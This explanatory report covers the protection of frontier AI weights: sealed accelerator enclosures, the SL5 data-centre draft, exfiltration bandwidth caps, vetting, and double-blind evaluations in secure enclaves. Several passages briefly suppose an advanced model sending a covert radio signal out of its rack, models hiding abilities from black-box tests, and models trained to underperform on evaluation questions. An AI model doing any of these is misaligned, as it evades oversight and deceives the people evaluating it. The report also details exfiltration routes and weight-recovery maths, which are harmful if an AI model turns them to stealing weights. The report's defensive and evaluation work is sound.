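Accelerators break often. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected stops. Not every fault requires a technician to open a case, and a service that answers prompts can usually keep running with one server missing. Still, each repair either breaks the seal or lets a thief who broke it blame the repair.

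Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody opens. The operator could include spare accelerators and leave broken ones in place, just as solid-state drives include spare memory to replace parts that fail. This is easier in NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, where all the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's systems, where each chip connects to its neighbours and a failed chip disrupts routing.

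### Chip, board, tray or rack

A larger enclosure is easier to build but gives a thief more for each break-in. The GPU counts in the table are for NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack.

| Boundary | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip package | Can be added early in manufacturing; tampering probably takes specialised equipment such as a focused ion beam | Needs the chipmaker's help; all the heat must cross a thin wall; separate CPU memory stays exposed |
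| Circuit board (2 GPUs, 1 CPU) | Can cover the CPU and its memory as well as the GPUs | Must fit each board design closely; NVLink crosses the wall |
| Tray (4 GPUs, 2 CPUs) | Standard dimensions, so quicker to design and install | NVLink crosses the wall; one fault can take four GPUs out of service |
| Rack (72 GPUs) | NVLink stays inside, so only the outside network needs encryption | Large surface to protect; frequent repairs; one break-in reaches every GPU |

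The last drawback is serious for weights because a single chip package holds only part of a large model, while a rack may hold all of it, along with the conversations of everyone using it.

An enclosure around the GPU package alone wouldn't protect the CPU's memory, which the interposer attacks on servers targeted. Enclosing the tray seems the most practical compromise with existing hardware, with a second barrier around the chips if the manufacturer is willing to add one. Petrie and Aarne also favour layers, since an outer enclosure makes it harder to reach the inner one with tools.

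### What companies and researchers have built

Apple protects servers against tampering in Private Cloud Compute, its commercial service for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple said in 2024 that it takes high-resolution images of each server's components, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. An inspector can compare a suspect machine with its images to look for added components.

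A switch that detects the lid opening is closer to FIPS Level 3 than to Level 4, because someone who cuts through another part of the case may not trigger it. This is a reasonable choice for Apple, which owns the servers and has guards controlling who can get near them, so the seal is a second line of defence. A developer who shipped the same server to an untrusted customer would rely on the seal alone.

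Work on stronger enclosures for accelerators is mostly at the design stage. The flexHEG papers propose a $10 million to $100 million programme whose first project is a tamper-evident enclosure, to be ready within one to three years. Petrie and Aarne gave tamper resistance lower priority because they expected companies to develop it anyway to protect weights. They also mention a working flexHEG prototype, but it measures a chip's power use and is not an enclosure.

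*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI clusters, cites work by Happel on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines cheap enclosures with sensors, radio jamming and unannounced inspections. It estimates that the materials would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster. These defenses are meant to stop an untrusted operator from sending data around monitored network links, rather than to keep a thief out.

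Another approach puts the PUF inside the chip package. *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) describes a design that derives a fingerprint from tiny timing differences in the silicon layer connecting the package's chips. The design would take up 0.23% more area and could reveal a substituted chip or altered wiring. The paper tests it only in simulation, and it identifies components but does not sense an intrusion.

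### Could a state get in?

Petrie and Aarne conclude that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, judging by the public literature, but that states can probably do so. They could not estimate what an attack would cost per device.

Nobody has publicly broken the Level 4 devices from IBM and Private Machines, but this is weak evidence of their strength because the makers publish little about how their protections work. Researchers did extract a key from an older IBM module, but they used the module's own commands and didn't open the case.

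There are good reasons to think Petrie and Aarne are right. A state can buy several copies of a product and ruin most of them while learning how to open the last one. According to the 2025 survey, the equipment for imaging and altering chips is getting cheaper. A state might also have had a weakness built in during design or manufacture. However, Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of more advanced protections in private US government projects, which outsiders can't assess.

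The cost of defeating each device matters much more for treaties than for protecting weights. A state that has to spend $100,000 on each of 100,000 chips would need $10 billion. A thief who spent $10 million opening one enclosure to steal weights would still pay far less than it costs to train a leading model, so even an enclosure that is expensive to open could fall short of NIST's aim of making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

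Designers can still make the attack slower. The survey suggests varying the design between chips, and making different sensors check and trigger one another so that an attacker can't study each one separately. Accelerators also stay in use for only about three years, and each new generation can fix known weaknesses. Delay also helps protect weights, since a model that takes two years to steal may be obsolete by then.

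Enclosures look most promising against attackers much less capable than a state, especially on a customer's premises. At present, a malicious customer can fit a cheap interposer and practise on the same server until the attack works. With a Level 4 enclosure around the tray, each failed attempt would erase the keys, and the customer would have to explain to the developer why the server needs new ones.

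## The data centre as the outer container

Nobody yet sells a rack of accelerators in an enclosure that erases its keys when someone drills through the wall, and chipmakers exclude some or all physical attacks from the threats their confidential computing is designed to stop. A data centre therefore has to rely on its building and staff to control who gets near the machines. How well they do this largely determines whether an attacker could use an interposer outside a laboratory.

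The most detailed public plan for such a building is version 0.1 of the SL5 standard (Thiergart et al., March 2026). The SL5 Task Force, which produced it, is a non-profit founded in 2025 whose technical group includes engineers from leading AI laboratories, government security specialists and data-centre companies. The draft covers only measures that a developer has to start years ahead, such as construction, chip orders and staff vetting. The task force hopes that a developer who has taken these measures could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

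The SL5 design is intended mainly for a laboratory whose models do much of its AI research. That explains its strictest rule, which is that the network must be air-gapped, meaning that it has no connection to any outside network. A public chat service couldn't operate under this rule because its users couldn't reach the model.

### Inside the air gap

The network may span several buildings, including offices, joined by encrypted lines. It contains smaller isolated networks, which the draft calls Weight Enclaves, that hold the protected models' weights. Any system that needs direct access to those weights has to run inside an enclave, whether it trains the model, answers prompts or studies the model's internal workings. Other systems on the network send requests to the enclaves and get results back.

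Enclaves run only software on an approved list, and every program must first be tested and cryptographically signed. Interactive coding is banned, so a researcher used to loading a model in a notebook, changing a line and running it again would have to submit each change for approval. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place outside the enclaves, on confined machines.

Signed code alone doesn't protect the weights, because the host computer still chooses the order in which the accelerator runs its operations. An attacker who controls the host might extract the weights by chaining permitted operations, such as a copy, a rearrangement and an export. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. The accelerator's firmware could accept only approved sequences, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research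 design. Alternatively, the operator could merge the operations into larger programs and check each one as a whole, which is more work but needs no help from the chipmaker.

### Walls, shielding and encryptors

All of this equipment sits in Red Zones, which follow the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. The rooms have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person.

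Motion sensors cover the interior. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes where secrets are in the open and within 15 where staff have locked them in approved containers. A running server, with plaintext weights in its HBM, presumably counts as open. The DDRop attack on memory needed physical access only once, for a few minutes, so an attacker may have installed the interposer before guards arrive, even if they arrive on time. The alarm is useful mainly because staff then know to take the servers out of service and inspect them.

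The room also needs radio shielding and filtered power, and each rack that processes protected models needs its own shielded enclosure. The specified reduction is 100 decibels from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. The number of traces an eavesdropper needs is inversely proportional to the signal's power, so, other things being equal, someone outside the rack would need about ten billion times as many as someone inside. The long-range experiment in *Kraken* used 2 million traces per weight without such a shield.

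Based on the published evidence, this is far more shielding than weights need. The arguments for it are that attackers may be years ahead of published research and that an advanced model could vary its own computation to send a covert radio signal. Thiergart and colleagues raise the second possibility and list the required shielding strength as an open question.

Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different companies. This follows a US National Security Agency (NSA) practice called the Rule of Two. If one device has a bug or a backdoor, the other still protects the traffic. Both devices must meet at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3. Cables carrying enclave traffic out of a Red Zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even when the traffic is encrypted. The rules for government rooms require this conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

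Using encryptors from two suppliers doesn't help if both rely on the same weak mathematics. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the NSA warned in December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though US authorities called the risk neither immediate nor widespread. A spy agency that records encrypted traffic today may be able to read it later. This may not matter much for a model that will be obsolete in two years, but research ideas and users' conversations can stay sensitive for longer. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance line can be made safe against a leading state, even with several encryptors.

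### The cap on outgoing traffic

The most unusual measure in the draft assumes that everything else has failed. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how many bits can leave per second, so that an intruder who has complete control inside still can't get the weights out in a reasonable time:

time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ outgoing rate

A trillion weights at one byte each are 8 × 10¹² bits. Thieves can halve that by rounding the weights to 4 bits.

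| Outgoing rate | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days |

These times assume the thief uses the whole line. A thief who takes 1% of a 1 Mbit/s line, to stay hidden among normal traffic, would need 25 years to steal the 8-bit version. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the cap, but say it should depend on the size of the model and the expected attackers.

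Whether a bandwidth cap is practical depends on what the model produces. Plain text takes about 32 bits per token, so a user receiving 50 tokens a second needs 1,600 bits a second, and a 1 Mbit/s line could serve 625 users at once, which is plenty for a research team. A service with a million simultaneous users would need 1.6 Gbit/s, enough to carry the weights out in 83 minutes. Splitting the service among 1,600 enclaves, each with its own 1 Mbit/s cap, helps against an intruder in one of them. But all 1,600 would probably run the same software, so someone who found a flaw in it could take a different slice of the model from each and still finish in 83 minutes.

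Compressing the text would help, and so would deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. The cap fails for small models with bulky output. For example, all the weights of a video model with 8 billion weights could be sent out through a single viewer's 5 Mbit/s connection in under four hours. The draft acknowledges that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary.

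Partial theft is harder to prevent. Half of the weights won't run as a model, though thieves with enough computing power might train replacements for some of the missing layers. If the developer has adapted a published model with low-rank adaptation, the secret part may be as little as 0.4% of the total, which would take about nine hours to copy out at 1 Mbit/s. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key, and a 32-byte key takes a quarter of a millisecond to send at that rate. The cap therefore protects a model only while thieves can't get hold of an encrypted copy stored outside the enclave.

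Such copies will exist because the draft requires them. Each enclave has to stay within one building, and enclaves in different buildings can't connect directly, so a transfer too large for the cap has to travel on an encrypted drive. This can be fast, since a terabyte on a one-hour car journey averages 2.2 Gbit/s, but training one model across several sites normally requires constant data exchange. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could instead train separately and synchronise once a day by courier, but they concede that training across sites may be infeasible under the rule.

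A cap on network traffic also does not prevent physical theft of the weights. A trillion one-byte weights fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail, which a person can carry out of the building in a minute.

### A data centre that only answers

A trained model needs much less contact with the outside world than one still in development. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) builds on that difference, describing purpose-built SL5 facilities that give up flexibility to protect trained models against the most advanced states.

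The design splits the facility into partitions and connects them with data diodes. A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, typically because an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. A service that answers prompts needs a path in and a path out. With a diode on each, an attacker can't send commands in through the line that carries answers out, or get a reply through the line that carries prompts in. The outgoing diode still passes whatever the facility sends it, including weights, so the facility still needs a limit on what leaves.

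That leaves the rules for messages between partitions, which RAND wants formally verified. Engineers write down exactly what a component must and must not do, then prove mathematically that the design meets the description. This is feasible only for small components, so the architecture keeps features to a minimum. It applies the method from the first concept down to the circuits. A proof covers only what the description includes, so if the description omits power consumption, for example, a verified component can still leak information through its power cable.

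RAND lists the facilities' operational limits as little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. A company that updates its models and serving software every few weeks could hardly operate under these limits.

RAND also says that developers could build such a facility today with proven technologies, although its researchers concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The facility's narrower purpose probably explains much of the change, since a building that runs one finished model on fixed software avoids most of what makes a research laboratory hard to protect. RAND's claim is still somewhat optimistic, because its next recommended step is detailed design and prototyping, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether accelerators with the security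 features they require will be available in time.

### What existing standards leave out

The US government has begun writing its own guidance. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which NIST published in July 2026 as SP 800-239, responds to the US AI Action Plan's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. They start from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers and examine what is different about AI.

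The reference design has four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. The access zone, where users and administrators come in, handles much more than it would in a scientific supercomputer. The storage zone often pulls in data from outside systems and may share models and tokens with external parties. This design is realistic for a commercial data centre, but very different from an enclave with one narrow, measured exit.

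The government's draft for AI data centres covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a separate initiative. Chipmakers leave defence against physical attacks to whoever looks after the machine, but the draft has no guidance yet on how to provide it.

The rules for intelligence rooms fill some of the gap, but they were written mainly with people and documents in mind. For instance, they specify how well the walls must muffle conversation, which matters for research secrets but hardly at all for weights. In an AI hall, a rack of 72 accelerators can give off more than 80 kilowatts of heat, and the pipes and ducts that remove it have to cross the secure wall without leaving a gap. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may call for a revised version of the rules with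 additions for AI data centres.

Accreditation is another weak point. In the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the room. The draft leaves open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### People with a reason to be in the room

Walls don't stop a technician who has come to replace a failed part, and accelerators fail so often that a large hall has a steady flow of people with tools and a good reason to be there.

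The SL5 draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels according to their access. Only those at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times. Everyone else, including a supplier's engineer, needs a continuous escort who logs what they do. The most sensitive operations on weights and keys require approval from two people, which the system can enforce by splitting a key so that neither holds all of it. A spy agency would then have to recruit two people, or recruit one and rely on the other not noticing. Recruiting one is probably easier, since few escorts could tell an interposer from a legitimate memory part.

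Private companies are weakest at vetting staff. Thiergart and colleagues propose a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, interviews with referees for the higher levels, and rescreening every 13 to 18 months. But a company can consult only sources it can lawfully access. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff, and it is hard to check foreign nationals to an equivalent standard. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5 and suggest that developers may need government help or new legal powers.

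These rules also depend on the developer employing or supervising everyone in the building. On rented machines, the technicians work for the cloud company, so the developer would have to get its vetting and escort rules into the contract and trust the company to follow them. On a customer's premises, the guards work for the customer, who is the likely thief, so the building adds nothing to the protection of the weights.

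OpenAI has adopted some milder measures of this kind. According to Babel's Ukrainian summary of a 2025 Financial Times report, the company kept much of its technology on systems isolated from the internet, controlled access to some rooms with fingerprint scanners and blocked internet connections that lacked specific approval. Under a policy called information tenting, staff working on the model o1 had to check that colleagues were on the same project before discussing it in shared offices.

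### Hardware on its way in and out

An attacker who can't get into the building may be able to alter something that the developer will bring inside. At SL5, suppliers would have to protect chips from tampering during design, manufacture and delivery, because a backdoor in the silicon would bypass all the security measures built on it. The developer would inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. It would also test a sample of accelerators to confirm that they keep the host out of their memory and reject unsigned firmware.

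Sampling works against widespread tampering but poorly against a single altered machine. If the developer inspects a fraction f of its servers and an attacker has altered k of them, then

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Inspecting a random 1% of servers gives a 63% chance of including at least one altered server if 100 have been altered, but a 1% chance if only one has, and one may be enough for a thief who wants the weights. The inspection must also be able to detect the change, and a careful backdoor would pass every functional check until someone triggered it. It makes more sense to inspect every one of the few servers that hold keys or a whole model.

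TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government, which examined data centre equipment that never handles model weights. China makes most or all of many critical components, including generators and transformers, and many parts take years to arrive. According to the study, one attack costing as little as $20,000 could shut a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The SL5 draft also counts such sabotage as a threat, and shielded racks and bandwidth caps do not protect against it. The link to theft is weaker. A recorder hidden in power equipment could measure the current, but the side-channel evidence suggests that this would reveal how busy the hall is and little about the model.

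If thieves rob a lorry carrying new servers to the data centre, the developer loses money and time but no weights, because the servers don't contain any yet. However, the thieves also get genuine processors with genuine attestation keys. The Milan and TEE.fail attacks showed that someone who owns such a machine can sometimes extract a key and forge attestation reports, so the developer should immediately remove stolen chips from its list of permitted identifiers. The theft of a used server leaving the data centre for repair or resale is more dangerous if its disks still hold readable data.

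Encryption makes drives much easier to dispose of. If the operator only ever wrote ciphertext to a drive, destroying the key makes the contents unreadable. Overwriting is less reliable on solid-state drives, which move data around internally and may keep old copies in spare areas that ordinary commands can't reach. Because a drive may also hold logs, cached prompts or temporary files that nobody encrypted, shredding is the safe choice for any drive that has been inside an enclave, and it costs very little compared with the model. Drives couriered between enclaves need the same care, and their keys need to travel separately.

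### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments place both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups but not determined states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about the ratings, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and states using advanced methods, and it believed that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Thiergart informally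 estimated that most laboratories were at SL2 to SL3 in 2025, so security seems to have improved by perhaps half a level since then, while the models have become far more valuable.

In response to the report, Anthropic called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security that requires government and industry to work together, and said that countering state attackers needs more investment. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema. As reported, neither company disputed the rating. *חשש בארה"ב*, on the Israeli news site ynet, points out that the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

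The companies' ratings cover their defences as a whole, and ordinary hacking may account for much of the shortfall. However, national security officials and data-centre operators told Gladstone that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a top US technology company's AI data centre. Gladstone's report does not identify the company or the method, so the thieves may never have entered the building.

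### The price of going slower

Hardly anyone in this debate argues that present defences are good enough against states. Participants disagree about who should pay for better ones and how much delay is acceptable while competitors carry on.

Rosen says that real protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access, which could slow model development. She thinks the companies need the government's help, including classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, puts more of the burden on the laboratories, which she says "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The two positions are compatible but lead to different policies. A legal requirement would slow every laboratory it covers equally, so none would fall behind the others by complying, but they could still fall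 behind rivals abroad.

One of the few concrete figures comes from Anthropic. According to ynet, a spokesperson said the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules for its development computers. Six weeks is a serious delay in this industry, and Anthropic is still far from having an air gap. SL5 would permanently slow daily work through requirements such as signed code for every experiment on the weights, escorts for every repair and couriers between sites. Nobody has published a measurement of this slowdown.

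Security measures that depend on the building are the most harmful to delay. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote Gladstone's report, warned in TIME that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because nobody can retrofit them to the necessary standard. Thiergart and colleagues share the concern, which is why their first draft concentrates on construction and procurement. Developers can keep the option of SL5 open without accepting its working restrictions now, but they do have to construct suitable buildings.

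Pressure to let more people in is also growing. In the week of the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems to assess the models and their safeguards. Evaluators who enter a Red Zone have to be vetted and escorted, and those who work from outside use some of the enclave's scarce bandwidth.

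## Evaluating a model without revealing the weights, the test or the results

A developer can load its model into a TEE together with the evaluator's questions instead of escorting evaluators through a Red Zone. In this double-blind evaluation, the evaluator can't see the weights and the developer can't see the test. Either side may also want to limit who learns the results, especially on dangerous capabilities.

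Outside testing depends largely on what developers choose to allow. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

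Test questions often leak by accident. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of research papers, 42% of which may have leaked test questions by entering them into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under terms that allowed OpenAI to train on them. Those leaks would amount to 4.7 million samples from 263 tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models and found that they inflate the scores of larger models more.

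A developer could also cheat deliberately, sometimes to lower a score, since a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities favors the developer. Petrie and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the questions could train a model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only when given those questions.

Evaluators therefore keep test questions secret, but running the test can reveal them to the model's developer. Scale AI, a data company, worked with the US government's AI testing centre on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The company's head of policy told FedScoop that it was key to use questions no model had seen before (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Scale has since put the questions to about 30 leading models. If it used the developers' ordinary services, their servers have received the questions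 in plaintext.

### What each side gives up

Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India compared five ways to run a private test. For the methods whose costs they measured, the table shows their figures for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on a test of 5,153 questions.

| Arrangement | Whom the two sides trust | What that party can see | Time per question | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator queries the developer's service | Developer | Questions | – | – |
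| Evaluator runs the model itself | Evaluator | Weights | – | – |
| Third party runs the test | Third party | Both | 0.0530 s | 26 GB |
| Test runs in a TEE | Chipmaker, and the host for physical security | Neither, if the hardware holds | 0.0535 s | 26 GB |
| Cryptographic protocol | Nobody, if both follow the protocol | Neither, but both know the architecture | 12.3 s | 199,000 GB |

The cryptographic protocol, secure multi-party computation, lets the two sides' computers jointly compute the answers by exchanging data that look random to each of them. Its privacy depends on mathematics instead of a chipmaker's design. But even for a model that is tiny by current standards, the whole test would take almost 18 hours instead of under five minutes, and each question would require about 39 GB of traffic.

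Most evaluators of closed models use the developer's service, sometimes under a contract that forbids logging. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, a Google DeepMind announcement, that such contracts have long kept outside prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues, who include the same three people, warn however that prompts could still enter training by mistake. They know of no case where a developer gave an outside evaluator a readable copy of a leading model's weights to protect the evaluator's test.

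### One evaluation, step by step

The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe uses PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined.

1. **Agree on the code.** The developer supplies code that runs the model, and the evaluator supplies code that asks the questions and may mark the answers. Each can practise on a mock version of the other's asset, with the right format and invented contents.
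2. **Attest the TEE.** One side starts the machine and pays for it. This lets that side switch the machine off but gives it no other privilege. Each side then checks the TEE's signed report for itself.
3. **Load the secrets.** The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the attested TEE can read them.
4. **Approve and run.** The TEE runs nothing until both sides have approved the code.
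5. **Release the result.** The TEE sends the agreed outputs to whichever side, or both, the parties named beforehand.
6. **Destroy the rest.** The machine shuts down, and the key that encrypted its memory disappears with it.

The approval step is hard because the code can be secret too. A developer's inference code may reveal how the model works, and an evaluator's marking code may reveal what the test checks for. Neither party wants to approve a program it can't read, because the program might leak that party's secrets.

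Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code from the other, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list includes adding two matrices, for example, but not opening a network connection. A tool checks the hidden code against the list and attests the result. The other side then knows the hidden code can't send anything out by itself, though the code could still write secrets into an output that the parties have agreed to release.

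### The 2024 rehearsal and the Gemini test

| | 2024 pilot | August 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, standing in for Anthropic's models | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Evaluator | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute; then Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Test | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions | Unused prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate safety test; Singapore's own private prompts |
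| Hardware | H100 with AMD SEV-SNP, on Microsoft's cloud | One H100 with Intel TDX, on Google's cloud |
| Real secrets at stake | None | Weights and questions |

The first pilot was a trial run on GPT-2. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that creating, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reading and approving code. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a less precise figure for the run, under two hours. The evaluators could see GPT-2's full architecture, which a developer of a secret model would not accept. Participants asked for something simpler than raw attestation data, like the padlock icon in a web browser.

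The second pilot used real secrets. AVERI tested Gemini with AILuminate prompts that no model had processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore used prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

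The pilot showed that a large company's lawyers and security staff will approve such an arrangement, and that a proprietary model can run in it from start to finish. Its technical report gives no scores, number of prompts or running time, and the "less than 5%" slowdown it quotes comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article. The model was also an easy case because it was over a year old, going by the July 2025 date of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*, and fits on one GPU, whereas the largest models need many.

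Trask and colleagues disclose three gaps in the protection:

- Gemini's inference software includes proprietary functions that aren't in any open-source library, and replacing them was too much work for the project. Some code therefore ran without inspection or a check against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- The operating system inside the TEE has published source code and reference measurements, but outsiders can't rebuild it and get the same file, because the build uses private signing keys.
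- Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

Each gap requires the evaluator to trust Google on a point that the design was meant to prove. Isaac and colleagues write that double-blind evaluations "eliminate" the old compromise between exposing the test and exposing the weights. The pilot greatly reduced that compromise, at least for accidental exposure. Google's ordinary logs did not record the prompts, so nobody could add them to training data by mistake.

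### Studying the internals without receiving the weights

Both pilots were black-box tests, in which the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Such tests can miss an ability that the model hides, or dangerous knowledge that remains after its developer tried to remove it. An evaluator has a better chance of finding either by examining the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next.

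*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes evaluators' access to model internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers agree deeper access allows better scrutiny, and that the secure set-ups built so far fall short of what is possible. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how to give evaluators more than black-box access securely.

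*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes keeping the weights in a TEE and giving the evaluator a standard set of instruments to use on them. The instruments return analytical signals but no raw weights. All their output passes through a controlled outlet that limits how much an evaluator can extract. The paper describes three ways to deploy the system, each dividing trust differently. According to the proposal, existing TEEs are ready for production, but the instruments still need to be built and tested.

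Researchers have since tried part of the idea. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe a test by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on their company's TEE service. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs, with software from the UK institute that copies activations as the model runs. Pour Demain's design would let an evaluator:

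- record activations;
- alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes;
- record which of the model's specialised sub-networks handle each token;
- measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

Confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% with the recording software attached. The recording software can't use the replayed job sequences that kept confidential mode's overhead low on the B200, because a replay skips the code that copies activations.

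Replay adds more time than encryption. In another set of timings, apparently from a different model, a task took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use, 1.567 seconds with the recording software, and 2.168 seconds with both the software and confidential mode, so most of the nearly fivefold slowdown would occur even without a TEE. That delay is acceptable for an evaluator with a few thousand questions, and McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest replaying every layer except those under study.

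### How much the results reveal

A TEE keeps the secrets in, but the parties have to let something out. The most that one output can reveal is

bits revealed ≤ log₂(number of possible outputs)

A pass-or-fail result has two possible values, so it reveals at most one bit, while a score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values and can reveal about 10 bits.

The table applies this to 1,000 questions with 500-token answers. The model resembles Llama 3.1 8B, whose 32 layers each output 4,096 numbers per token. The last column assumes an outgoing line limited to 1 Mbit/s, like the capped enclave exit in the previous section.

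| What the TEE releases | Maximum information | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| One pass or fail | 1 bit | Instant |
| Number of correct answers | 10 bits | Instant |
| Pass or fail for each question | 1,000 bits | 1 millisecond |
| Full answers | 16 million bits (2 MB) | 16 seconds |
| Activations from one layer | 33 billion bits (4 GB) | 9 hours |
| Activations from all layers | 1 trillion bits (131 GB) | 12 days |

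The model's weights take up 16 GB at 16 bits each, so a full set of activations from this small test is eight times the size of the model.

Activations can also give away weights directly. Suppose an evaluator records what goes into one weight matrix W and what comes out. Each token supplies one input x and one output y = Wx. After 4,096 tokens with sufficiently different inputs, the evaluator can arrange the inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y, and solve

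W = Y X⁻¹

That takes about as many tokens as eight answers, or somewhat more to average out rounding errors. The side-channel experiments needed thousands or millions of traces for a single weight. Real instruments would more likely show the output of a whole layer, which combines several matrices with functions like ReLU and is much harder to separate into its parts. Still, an outlet for internal signals needs to release findings, such as whether a detector for hidden knowledge fired, and keep the raw activations inside.

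Full answers pose less risk to the weights. An evaluator could train an imitation of the model on them, but so could any customer of the public service. Trask and colleagues' diagram of their system shows only aggregate scores leaving the TEE, but in the Gemini run AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them. This was probably unavoidable, because people often have to read an answer to decide whether it is harmful.

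Who receives an output matters as much as how much data it contains. The developer's code reads the questions to answer them, so hidden instructions in it could copy the questions into the answers. The developer learns nothing from this if only the evaluator receives the answers. A score sent to both sides can leak little if it is rounded. Computers normally store a score as a 64-bit number, so an unrounded score could secretly carry 64 bits, and four could carry an entire 256-bit encryption key. The evaluator's code therefore must not have access to keys or weights. Limits on output also need to cover all the runs together, since 1,000 single-bit results add up to 1,000 bits.

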